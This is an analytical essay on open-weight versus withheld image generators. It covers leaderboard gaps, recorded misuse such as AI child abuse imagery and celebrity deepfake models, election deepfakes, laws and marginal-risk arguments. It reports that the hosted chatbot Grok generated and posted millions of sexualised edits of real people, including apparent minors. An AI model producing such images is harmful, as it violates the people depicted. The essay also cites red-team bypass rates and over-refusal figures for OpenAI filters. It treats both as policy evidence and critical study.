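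The other reason is that when a lab sells access to a model, rivals can train their own models on its output. Nobody outside OpenAI could prompt DALL-E in 2021, but anyone could send GPT-4o thousands of prompts, save the pictures, and train another model on the pairs. The captions in these pairs fit their pictures far better than alt text from the web does. BLIP3-o's developers used about 60,000 examples made this way for the last stage of its training. *ShareGPT-4o-Image*, a public dataset from 2025, contains 91,000, roughly half new pictures and half edits of existing ones. A collection of that size would cost about $15,000 at the 16.7 cents a picture that Artificial Analysis lists for GPT Image 1 at its best setting.

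How far this imitation goes is uncertain. The dataset's creators used it to improve Janus-Pro, a small open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The original Janus-Pro stands at 532, slightly below DALL-E 2, but the improved version has no entry to show how much of the gap to GPT-4o it closed. A small set of good examples can teach a model a style or a habit, but it cannot add parameters.

The same board has one set of scores for all models, so it can be used to compare models across several years. It dates models by month, so the lags are approximate. It dates DALL-E 2 to September 2022, when OpenAI dropped the waiting list.

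| Closed model | Month | Score | First open model on the board to equal it | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | September 2022 | 542 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, December 2022 | 548 | 3 months (8 from the announcement) |
| DALL-E 3 | September 2023 | 776 | Playground v2.5, February 2024 | 776 | 5 months |
| Midjourney v6 | December 2023 | 874 | Infinity 8B, February 2025 | 874 | 14 months |
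| GPT Image 1 | April 2025 | 1010 | Ideogram 4.0 (Quality), June 2026 | 1011 | 14 months |
| Nano Banana (Google) | August 2025 | 986 | FLUX.2 [dev], November 2025 | 1000 | 3 months |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 1100 | None by September 2026 | – | Over 10 months |
| GPT Image 2 | April 2026 | 1171 | None by September 2026 | – | Over 5 months |

The result for DALL-E 3 is robust. *Image Generators in the Arena*, an article on an early version of the ranking, already ranked the sharper "HD" setting of DALL-E 3 only just ahead of Playground v2.5. The other results are less robust, since a change of a point or two would shift some of them by months.

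### Open and closed models in late 2026

At the end of September 2026 the leader was OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, with 1195 points. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, released that month, was the best open model, in eighteenth place with 1035. The expected win rate for OpenAI's model is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-160/400}}\approx 0.72$$

The gap between open and closed models has fluctuated. In September 2023, DALL-E 3 led the best open model by 99 points. The gap doubled when Midjourney v6 arrived that December, shrank to 49 in August 2024 with the first FLUX models, and was 171 after GPT Image 2 was released. Open models keep reaching the level of older closed ones while the closed ones improve. Qwen-Image-2.1 outscored every closed model on the board that was released before November 2025, which puts open weights about ten months behind.

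These scores depend heavily on who votes. Earlier in 2026, when Artificial Analysis based its ranking on votes from visitors to its website, GPT Image 2 scored 1339 and the best open model, a version of Nvidia's Cosmos3, scored 1230. By September the gap between them had grown from 109 points to 178. A hosted model from HiDream went from 10 points above Google's Nano Banana 2 to 104 below it. Artificial Analysis' companion ranking, the *Image Editing Leaderboard*, now uses votes from a panel recruited through the survey company Prolific, plus public votes from before 2026. If the main ranking made the same change, the paid panel liked some models much less than the website's visitors had.

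Arena, a rival site that also runs blind votes, has shown a larger lead for the top model. In April, *a new top banana* (2026), a blog post on Duke University's website, reported that GPT Image 2 was more than 240 points ahead, the widest margin in the ranking's history. The post attributed this to a language model that plans the layout and checks the spelling before drawing. A model with that lead would win about 80% of votes against the runner-up, whereas Artificial Analysis later had GPT Image 2 only 47 points above Nano Banana 2. The April figure may have been inflated, since a May entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says the site had updated the model's score to reflect its full user base.

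Several open models have come out since September. TechNode's *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Chinese company MiniMax had released H3-Image. A day later, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *MiniMax H3-Image 发布后，登顶AA文生图、图像编辑开放权重双榜* (2026), it led the open models on Artificial Analysis for both generating images from text and editing them. The site gave no score, so the gap between H3-Image and OpenAI's model is unclear. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that the highest-placed Chinese model on Arena, open or closed, in the last full week of November was ByteDance's Seedream 5.5, in eleventh place.

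Developers' own tests tend to show a smaller gap. Alibaba said that Qwen-Image-2.1 beat Nano Banana 2 (Martindale, 2026, *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*), but Artificial Analysis puts it 89 points behind. Nvidia released the weights of its first Nemotron image model on 25 November. The model beats GPT Image 2 on one benchmark, according to Faisal (2026, *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*). It generates images token by token, as DALL-E did, and its licence permits only non-commercial research.

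Part of the gap exists because companies that publish weights now often hold back their best models. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen-Image-2.1 after it had begun offering the stronger Qwen-Image-3.0, which scores 1076, through its servers in July. Black Forest Labs sells access to three versions of FLUX.2 that score between 1002 and 1027, and publishes the weights of another that scores 1000. Releasing the stronger models would narrow the gap but not close it.

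Home use was the slowest milestone to reach for DALL-E, but people can now run new models at home almost as soon as the weights are released. Qwen-Image-2.1 has 7 billion parameters and can draw a picture in less than 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes a model with 5.6 billion parameters that runs on cards with 8 gigabytes of memory, about what Stable Diffusion needed in 2022. Engineers made it fit by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. They also trained a fast version that needs 16 steps, compared with 150 for GLIDE, and makes a picture in under nine seconds on a mid-range gaming card.

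In the company's own tests, this model ranked first among open models, ahead of Qwen-Image-2.1, and scored 91 points higher than an earlier model that has a score of 941 on Artificial Analysis's public ranking. The same gain on that ranking would put it at about 1032, level with Qwen-Image-2.1 and above GPT Image 1, which OpenAI had sold only through its servers eighteen months earlier.

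## Recorded misuse of open image models

OpenAI and Google withheld their models mainly because they expected deception, harassment and biased pictures. By late 2026 watchdogs, researchers and journalists had gathered four years of evidence on how people misuse image generators. Most of it concerns sexual pictures of children or non-consenting adults. Evidence that generated pictures have deceived voters is much weaker.

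Tracing a picture to an open model is hard because nobody logs what people generate on their own computers. Some pictures contain data about the software that made them, but many don't. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as the fine-tuned models people share, offenders' messages to each other, and pictures found online.

### Images of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, may legally view and assess images of child sexual abuse to get them removed from the internet. It began to monitor AI-generated material in early 2023 and published its first report on the subject that October. By then its analysts had seen offenders use AI to alter existing pictures of survivors the analysts already knew. In a second report, in July 2024, the IWF warned that better technology would quickly make such material more common, more extreme and more realistic.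 It also described a survivor in her twenties whose childhood pictures offenders have used to fine-tune models that others can download for free.

In 2025, Internet Watch Foundation analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, according to the charity's third report, *Harm without limits* (2026). The number of AI videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and 65% of them were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images. The charity's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the total rose 14%, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024.

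In October, an update from bdnews24, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), reported 6,310 images from January to June, 40% more than in all of 2025.

| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | About 4,600 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not stated |

The total rose in 2025 only because of the videos. The number of still images fell by about a third, so the 40% increase is relative to an unusually low year. Even so, analysts found nearly as many still images in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2024.

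The counts cover only what analysts found and assessed, so they depend partly on where and how long the analysts looked. Offenders share much of the material privately, beyond the charity's reach. AI-generated items remain a small part of the abuse material the charity deals with. Some of the harm also appears in reports from children in Britain, who can ask a service called Report Remove to block sexual pictures of themselves. By October 2026, the service had received more reports about faked or altered pictures that year than in all of 2025.

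Fairly strong evidence links AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery to open models, though it comes from analysts' observations rather than a count of images by model. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders because they run privately and without moderation. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, its analysts found 202 specialised models, including some that generated likenesses of identified victims. Offenders need a base model's weights to make and share such models.

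Some of these forums also warn members that hosted models could identify them, and ban anyone who uses one for this purpose. This fits the argument for withholding models, but members of such forums are probably more careful than other offenders. Hosted models have also been misused. Indicator reported in 2026 that the IWF had found sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13 made with the app for Grok, a hosted system from Elon Musk's company xAI.

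### Illegal pictures in LAION-5B

Within a year of Stable Diffusion's release, *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a paper for the Stanford Internet Observatory, discussed the implications of image generators for child sexual abuse material and how developers might limit the harm. David Thiel then examined LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training images.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) showed that LAION's filter had missed some illegal pictures. *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (404 Media, 2024) reports more than 3,000 suspected items, of which 1,008 were confirmed. The suspected items made up about one in two million entries in the collection. These were records of real children's abuse, and anyone who downloaded the full collection for training could have ended up with copies.

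LAION withdrew the dataset at once. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the volunteers spent eight months working with the Stanford group and anti-abuse organisations in Canada and Britain. In August 2024 they released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with thousands of links removed. Thiel commended the improvements.

Cleaning the list did not change the models that engineers had already trained on it. The Stanford group asked anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, and wanted an older version of Stable Diffusion to disappear from ordinary websites. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download", particularly versions that lacked safeguards and that people often used to make abusive pictures. Websites that do this still can't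 recall the copies people already have.

The discovery of child abuse images in LAION-5B does not show that they made Stable Diffusion capable of producing such material. According to the IWF, a generator that has learned about children and sexual activity separately can combine the two unless something prevents it. Stability AI's founder had given the same reason for removing sexual pictures from the training data of version 2.0. Excluding all the abuse images from LAION-5B would have spared the victims a further violation, but a model trained on the rest could probably still have been misused.

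The problem also extended to closed models. ABC News names Midjourney, a hosted generator, among the systems that drew on LAION's index, and Google trained Imagen and Parti on the earlier LAION-400M. Thiel could search LAION-5B because its links were public, but outsiders have not been able to run the same check on the private collections of OpenAI or Google.

### Sexual images of adults without consent

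People made sexual fakes with Stable Diffusion before its official release, using research weights that leaked in August 2022. The best measurement of what followed is *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study that counted fine-tuned models that generate pictures of a particular real person. For ethical reasons, the researchers made no pictures and relied on the names, descriptions, labels and download counts that hosting sites publish.

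For their largest count, the researchers collected every model that uploaders had labelled "Celebrity" on a popular model-sharing site. They found 34,439, with 14,908,183 downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. They treated all of these as deepfake models because an initial check had shown that nearly all models with the label were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people.

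The 100 most downloaded models accounted for only about a tenth of the downloads, so demand was spread over many people. Of those 100, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Most of the women were labelled as actors or musicians, but some people with that label were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

2,804 accounts had uploaded at least one of these models. Half uploaded exactly one, and a single account uploaded 975. Tips on the site for all the models together came to roughly 1,500 dollars, so money was not much of an incentive there.

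Hawkins and colleagues then labelled a smaller sample by hand. It consisted of 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, the newer open model from Black Forest Labs, on the same site and on Hugging Face. They left out versions that few people had downloaded.

| | Stable Diffusion versions | FLUX versions |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Models of real people | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
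| On Hugging Face | 11 | 186 |
| On the other site | 799 | 1,085 |
| Share depicting women | 95% | 97% |

About five months after FLUX's release, models of real people based on it had been downloaded 721,705 times on the larger site, compared with 759,049 times for those based on Stable Diffusion. Uploads of "Celebrity" models had also jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX came out. The timing suggests that a better open model can add to misuse even when older ones are freely available, although cheaper fine-tuning was spreading in the same period.

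These figures don't measure how many images people made, since one download may produce thousands of images or none, and one person may download many models. The site forbids sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders have a reason to hide what a model is for, and the researchers had to look for hints. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were labelled "sexy", while only 0.2% were labelled "nude". Some of the rest were surely used for jokes and fan art, but the study missed every model that people shared privately.

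This study ties a misuse to open weights more closely than any other evidence does, because every model in it is an altered copy of an open one. Hawkins and colleagues also note that the filters of hosted models make such pictures harder to produce. The altered models spread through websites, and the sites' rules evidently matter. Hugging Face prohibits content that depicts people without their consent, and the team found fewer than 200 of these models there. The other site had no clear rule against a model of a real person as long as the sample pictures weren't sexual. It did prohibit realistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no model there designed to produce them. The site had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models made for child abuse images.

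In many of the best-known cases, nobody has publicly established which model was involved. Apps that make fake nude pictures may run on open models, but victims and schools have no way to tell. The IWF's 2026 report describes 20 girls in Spain, aged 11 to 17, who came forward in 2023 as victims of such apps. In South Korea in 2024, thousands of sexual fakes circulated through groups organised around more than 200 schools and universities, as well as the military. More than 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

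### Grok

The largest recorded burst of such pictures came from a hosted model, Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, users began publicly asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in underwear or bikinis. Grok generated the images and posted them on X.

Because the pictures were public, several groups could count them. The New York Times (2026) estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the images Grok posted, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the period for that figure as nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, looked at 11 days, from 29 December to 8 January. It used an AI tool to help classify a sample of 20,000 images, found 12,995 of them sexualised, and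 scaled the result up to Grok's total output:

$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000}\times 4.6\text{ million}\approx 3.0\text{ million}$$

The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, which scales up to about 23,000. This estimate is rougher because it is based on so few cases. Even if the tool made no mistakes, sampling error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

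Both totals depend on what counts as sexualised. According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, the CCDH's definition includes anyone in underwear or swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group didn't examine the prompts, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of invented ones and is not a count of victims. A separate study of more than 20,000 images, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), supports the general picture. It found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the images and judged that 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger.

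On 9 January xAI limited image editing to paying users, and five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block the chatbot, and authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to an NBC News report listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images.

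In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit material on the platform despite the restrictions. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had opened an inquiry after the first reports about Grok. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom was still pressing X in October, this time over its moderation of illegal hate and terrorist content.

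None of this harm came from open weights. xAI hosted Grok and could refuse requests, but did not do so adequately. Grok's 3 million pictures in 11 days cannot be compared directly with the 15 million downloads in 25 months in the Oxford study, because nobody knows how many pictures the downloaded models produced. The New York Times reported that Grok's output over those few days exceeded the collections of sexual deepfakes on other websites, but those collections contain only what people chose to publish, while Grok posted its pictures automatically.

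Still, regulators knew to approach xAI, which could change the model for all its users within two weeks. No company can change a fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion on somebody's own computer.

### Political deception

The labs warned most often about deception, and the 2024 elections let researchers test that prediction. WIRED compiled a database of AI use in elections worldwide that year. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 of its cases in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

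They first asked whether anyone had meant to deceive, and thought that in 39 cases no one had. These included parodies, chatbots that gave wrong answers, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a copy of his own voice. In 19 of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, the aim was apparently to improve the material, not to mislead voters.

The two researchers estimated that, without AI, a fake similar to any of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars, for example to hire a voice actor or someone skilled with Photoshop. When Donald Trump shared pictures suggesting that the singer Taylor Swift and her fans supported him, some were AI-generated, but two were real photographs of one supporter in a T-shirt. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the News Literacy Project, which recorded seven times as many cheap fakes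 (ordinary edits, such as slowed-down videos) as AI-generated ones in the American election.

A database of known fakes can't include fakes that nobody noticed. A few hundred dollars per fake also adds up for someone who wants thousands, whereas with a generator the thousandth costs no more than the first. The two researchers reply that getting people to see and believe a falsehood is harder than producing it, and that people mostly accept claims that suit what they already think. That seems right for most propaganda, but the 78 cases don't directly test how persuasion works.

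In their review, Kapoor and Narayanan did not try to measure the loss of trust in genuine pictures, a harm that OpenAI had stressed for DALL-E 2. They agree that politicians can dismiss real but embarrassing recordings as AI-generated, and they count this among the real dangers of the technology.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) supports the finding that much political AI content is not secret, but explains it differently. It distinguishes obvious from hidden uses of AI, and promotional from derogatory ones. Influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to promote their own side with it, because a hidden attack could bring legal trouble or damage their reputations. Journalists and fact-checkers had not expected this. The study contrasts its explanation with accounts, including earlier work by Kapoor and Narayanan, that emphasise the quality, cost and distribution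 of fakes. If the study is right, the restraint seen in 2024 depended on legal and reputational risks that could weaken.

The number of political deepfakes had apparently grown by 2026. In April, The American Prospect (2026) described American politics as inundated with them. Most state laws on deepfakes only require campaigns to disclose that they used AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told the magazine that lawmakers would always be "addressing yesterday's problems". This growth does not establish that deepfakes changed anyone's vote.

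The link to open image models is weaker for political pictures than for sexual ones. WIRED's database includes cloned voices, videos and chatbot errors as well as pictures, and Kapoor and Narayanan did not sort the cases by generator. Someone who wants a flattering picture of a candidate does not need an unfiltered model, since many hosted models will generate it.

### Bias

Measured results do not show that open models are more biased than hosted ones. In the most direct comparison, by Lee and colleagues, the open DALL-E mini showed less gender bias than the hosted DALL-E 2, although DALL-E mini's smeared faces make that result doubtful. OpenAI's safety filters had also added bias, which the company then had to correct.

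Both kinds of model learn from captioned pictures on the web, which are the most likely source of the bias in both. Hawkins and colleagues cite research by Hao and others which found that generators sexualise women more often than men, and they attribute this partly to sexual pictures in the training data. Hosting matters more once someone finds a fault. OpenAI could retrain DALL-E 2 and give every user the corrected version, but when the developers of an open model publish a better one, people may keep using the old one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face in early 2025, two years after Stability AI had moved on to version 2.1.

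### The legal response

Lawmakers have concentrated on sexual images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent, including pictures made with AI. Websites that host users' content must remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. The act covers publication and does not restrict the models, so it applies equally to pictures made with Grok or on a home computer.

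Britain has gone further and made some models themselves illegal. The government announced the measure in February 2025 as part of its Crime and Policing Bill, which makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images. The bill was still before the House of Lords in March 2026. bdnews24 reported that by October it was illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed for this purpose, with penalties of up to five years in prison.

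This offence fits the evidence about open models fairly well. It applies to the specialised versions that offenders exchange, and police can act on possession without proving which pictures a model produced. General-purpose models such as Stable Diffusion remain legal because their developers did not design them for abuse. Offenders are still hard to find, since they can keep the files on a private computer with no connection to any website.

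The government has also moved to let approved bodies such as the IWF test AI models for this capability before release. Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, wants a legal duty as well and argues that companies must "build tools which cannot be abused this way". The operator of a hosted model could try to comply by using filters and monitoring, but the developer of an open model would have to prevent anyone from fine-tuning the ability back in, which Hawkins and colleagues consider difficult to do completely.

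The European Union and the United States are behind Britain on this point. The EU is negotiating a directive that would criminalise creating, possessing or distributing such models, and the Internet Watch Foundation used the October figures to press for it in *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026). As of March 2026 the United States had no federal law explicitly against such models. American prosecutors can charge people who produce AI-generated abuse images. They can use child abuse law if a real child appears and obscenity law if not, but one district court has held that the constitution may protect purely private possession.

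## Did the open models defeat the case for withholding?

People have fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and FLUX, which anyone can download, to generate likenesses of celebrities. They could not do this with DALL-E 2 or Imagen because OpenAI and Google withheld the weights. The two companies therefore kept their own models out of this practice but did not stop it. Whether withholding was still worthwhile depends on its purpose. OpenAI and Google had at least four purposes: to prevent misuse anywhere, to avoid causing it themselves, to limit bias in their own products, and to buy time.

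### Preventing misuse and not causing it

Open models most weakened the argument that withholding could keep such models from being misused anywhere. That would have required every group able to build a comparable model to hold back, and OpenAI and Google controlled only their own decisions. By the end of 2022, at least eight other groups had published weights: the makers of CogView, ruDALL-E, minDALL-E and DALL-E mini, as well as LAION, CompVis, Runway and Stability AI.

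Withholding may still have delayed some misuse, because the first open models were worse than the withheld ones. In 2023 human judges still rated DALL-E 2's pictures more realistic than those of its open rivals. People who make fakes seem to care about quality, judging by how quickly they took up FLUX, so OpenAI and Google probably delayed the most convincing fakes by some months.

A company can avoid causing misuse itself, whatever other developers do. In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues say they know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual pictures of particular people, although researchers got some sexual content past its filters. They attribute most abuse of this kind to a few open models that developers trained on pornography and safeguarded poorly.

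Some researchers withheld their weights even after Stable Diffusion was public. *MultiFusion* (2023) describes a generator that accepts prompts in several languages and can combine text with pictures in a prompt. Its developers expected it to produce inappropriate images, as Stable Diffusion did, and thought its extra abilities would make the problem worse. They decided not to publish the weights "in their current form". They could hardly have expected this to stop people from generating such images, since Stable Diffusion had been out for nine months, but it could keep their own model from adding more.

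Withholding a model's weights gives a company the means to prevent misuse, but the company still has to use those means. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues analysed posts on Reddit forums and found that Grok's hosted video tool was less strongly associated with sexual content than the leading open video models. Weeks later, people were using Grok to undress people in photographs, at a peak rate of 7,751 sexualised pictures an hour.

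OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) shows how much a hosted model's safety can depend on filters. The company tested its best image model with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and about 1.1% of them succeeded. Among the sexual prompts, 0.5% succeeded, 10.4% produced an acceptable picture, and the safeguards blocked the other 89.1%. Someone running the weights themselves could leave out these safeguards, so publishing the weights would remove most of the protection in that category. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, and a persistent user might succeed more often.

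### Bias and time

Open models did not prevent companies from reducing bias in their own products. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares GPT-4o's image generator with DALL-E 3 on prompts such as "a doctor", which don't specify sex or race. In pictures of individuals, the share of men fell from 86% to 79%, and the share of people classed as white fell from 90% to 67%. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and men were still a large majority, but the company could give every ChatGPT user the improved version.

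Google's stricter policy of withholding Imagen from the public because of its bias made sense for its own product. But once DALL-E mini was popular, the policy did little for the people such pictures misrepresent. Google had also learned about the problem partly through open data. Saharia and colleagues wrote that the outside audit of LAION-400M showed the value of rigorous dataset checks.

Withholding gave the labs time, though on most tests their lead over open models in 2022 lasted between three months and about a year. OpenAI used the time to improve its filters and correct some of DALL-E 2's biases, but lawmakers needed much longer. Maarten Sap, an AI researcher who had tested DALL-E 2 for OpenAI, told The Washington Post that asking whether OpenAI had acted responsibly was the wrong question, because the United States had so little law against harmful uses of the technology (*AI-generated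 images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy*, 2022). The federal Take It Down Act followed in 2025, so the labs would have needed a lead of about three years.

A company can't take back a model after publishing it, so a company that is unsure how much harm its model will do has another reason to wait. That reason weakens once someone else has published a model that is about as good.

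### The case for openness

Mostaque told The Washington Post that OpenAI's restrictions were a typical "paternalistic approach of not trusting users". He said that people who used tools such as Stable Diffusion or Photoshop unethically should be ashamed and take responsibility.

Filters do block legitimate requests. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generator on prompts from people trying to break its rules, its filters let through forbidden content 4.5% of the time and wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well reduced the first figure to 2.9% but raised the second to 14.4%. But Mostaque's argument concerns the freedom of the person typing the prompt, and the person shown in a faked picture did not consent to it and gets little help from its maker's shame.

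Other arguments for openness concern benefits that researchers can check. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five: more people can decide what a model should be allowed to do, businesses can adapt it more freely, scientists can study it more easily, outsiders can scrutinise it, and fewer companies dominate the market. The paper qualifies several of these. For example, weights alone don't let researchers trace a model's bias to its training data, and open models do little to reduce the market power of the companies that make the chips.

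The benefit to science is well supported in image generation. Crowson's team could not test DALL-E because OpenAI refused access, and other researchers studied minDALL-E in its place. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire hosted models, after which no one can repeat experiments on them.

How much an open release helps outside scrutiny depends on what else the developer discloses. LAION's public links made Thiel's audit possible, but the developers of open video models have disclosed much less. Kamachee and colleagues looked for safeguards against sexual deepfakes in the reports on ten popular models. None described testing whether users could fine-tune the model to produce such material, or running a limited-access trial before release. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

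Hugging Face hosts most of the open models in this history. One of its researchers, Solaiman (2023), argues against treating release as a choice between open and closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More closed levels concentrate power in the developer, and more open levels make risks harder to control.

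Imagen was fully closed when Google announced it. OpenAI began staged access to DALL-E 2 in April 2022, opened it to anyone as a hosted service in September, and let outside developers use it in their own software in November, as *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) announced. Stable Diffusion went from a hosted test to a public download in a few weeks. A developer can learn something at each level of access before moving to the next, but the step to a public download is larger than the others because CompVis could not have withdrawn Stable Diffusion after taking it. OpenAI could have closed its service again at any point up to November.

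### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the debate should focus on marginal risk, the test that OpenAI had applied to its small GLIDE model. They compare open models with both closed models and older tools, divide the assessment into six steps, and apply them to sexual pictures made without consent:

1. **The threat.** Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know and of public figures.
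2. **The existing risk.** People had long used Photoshop for this. Before the 2022 generators, a chat bot based on older methods had already made more than 100,000 sexualised pictures of women.
3. **The existing defences.** Websites can remove the pictures, and a non-profit organisation coordinates removal across several of them.
4. **The added risk.** A user can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person. Once that user shares the result, people without editing skills can make the pictures too.
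5. **New defences.** Nobody can realistically stop general-purpose models from spreading, since many run on a laptop or a phone. Authorities and websites can act against the distribution of models made for abuse.
6. **Uncertainties.** People will go on misusing the models they already have, even if later ones are safer.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose "considerable marginal risk" here. Their co-author Alondra Nelson was one of the two officials to whom Anna Eshoo had complained about Stable Diffusion.

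They found much weaker evidence for most other dangers. They checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from disinformation to biological weapons, and six had an incomplete analysis. An incomplete analysis doesn't prove that a danger is small, but the method still supports the labs' warnings about harassment much better than their warnings about political deception.

The result also depends on the timing of the comparison. Stable Diffusion 1.4 added a great deal to what people could do at home in August 2022. Version 2.0 added less, because version 1.5 was already public. If each of ten releases increases the total harm by 10%, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the harm ends up about 2.6 times as large as at the start ($1.1^{10}\approx2.6$).

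A comparison on the day of release can also miss what users do next. Kamachee and colleagues note that by September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion came out, a new technique could teach a model like it someone's face from three to five photographs. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot cover risks nobody has thought of, and that it doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds that most evaluations of open models fail to compare them systematically with existing tools. It also warns that fine-tuning after release can weaken a model's protections, and recommends setting conditions that trigger a new comparison.

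### Whether later developers' choices matter

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that there is little point in making the next model safer if harmful ones are already public. Their best evidence comes from Stable Diffusion. Stability AI filtered sexual pictures from the training data for version 2, but apparently not for the versions before and after it. The researchers counted the models fine-tuned from each version on a popular sharing site.

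| Version | Sexual training pictures | Fine-tuned models tagged as sexual | Ratio to other fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 |
| XL | Not stated | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The count of sexual models fell by more than 99% between versions 1 and 2, but this overstates the filter's effect. Judging by the ratios, the number of other models fell almost as steeply, from about 76,000 to about 900, so few people were adapting version 2 for any purpose. The ratio, which fell by more than half, is a better guide. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the model's design and users' preferences may also have contributed. They also count sexual content in general, as a rough indicator of content made without consent.

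The same history partly supports the sceptics. Users could stay with version 1.5, so the filter may have done more to change which model people misused than to reduce misuse. Kamachee and colleagues answer that small obstacles still deter people, and compare the problem with digital piracy. One study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though the pirated copies were still online. The comparison is imperfect because a would-be pirate can buy the film instead, while someone who wants a sexual fake of a classmate has no lawful substitute. But many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill, and small obstacles would probably make some of them give up.

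Websites have had mixed results in restricting models. In May 2025 a large model-sharing site banned models of real people after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users then copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to another host, where some remained available for nearly five months.

The two groups of researchers disagree less than their emphasis suggests. Stella Biderman, who had worked on VQGAN-CLIP, is an author of both papers. Both groups consider sexual fakes a serious risk of open models and want action against the distribution of models made for abuse, and neither argues for a general ban on open models.

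### The unilateralist's curse

OpenAI and Google could not prevent misuse by restricting their own models, because any capable group could release one without the others' consent. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) examines the general problem, in which several agents all want what is best for everyone and any one of them can take a step that affects the rest. It shows that if each acts on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best.

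If $n$ groups decide independently, and each has a probability $p$ of releasing a model, the chance that at least one does so is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

If ten groups each independently have a 10% chance of releasing a model, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A release is therefore likely even though each group would probably withhold its model.

Honest mistakes are enough to produce the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a release would do one unit more harm than good, and each group's estimate of its net value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single group will wrongly think the release beneficial about 16% of the time. With ten groups, at least one will think so about 82% of the time, and the most optimistic group in effect decides for all the others. To counter this, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity",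 under which each group gives weight to the others' judgement as well as its own.

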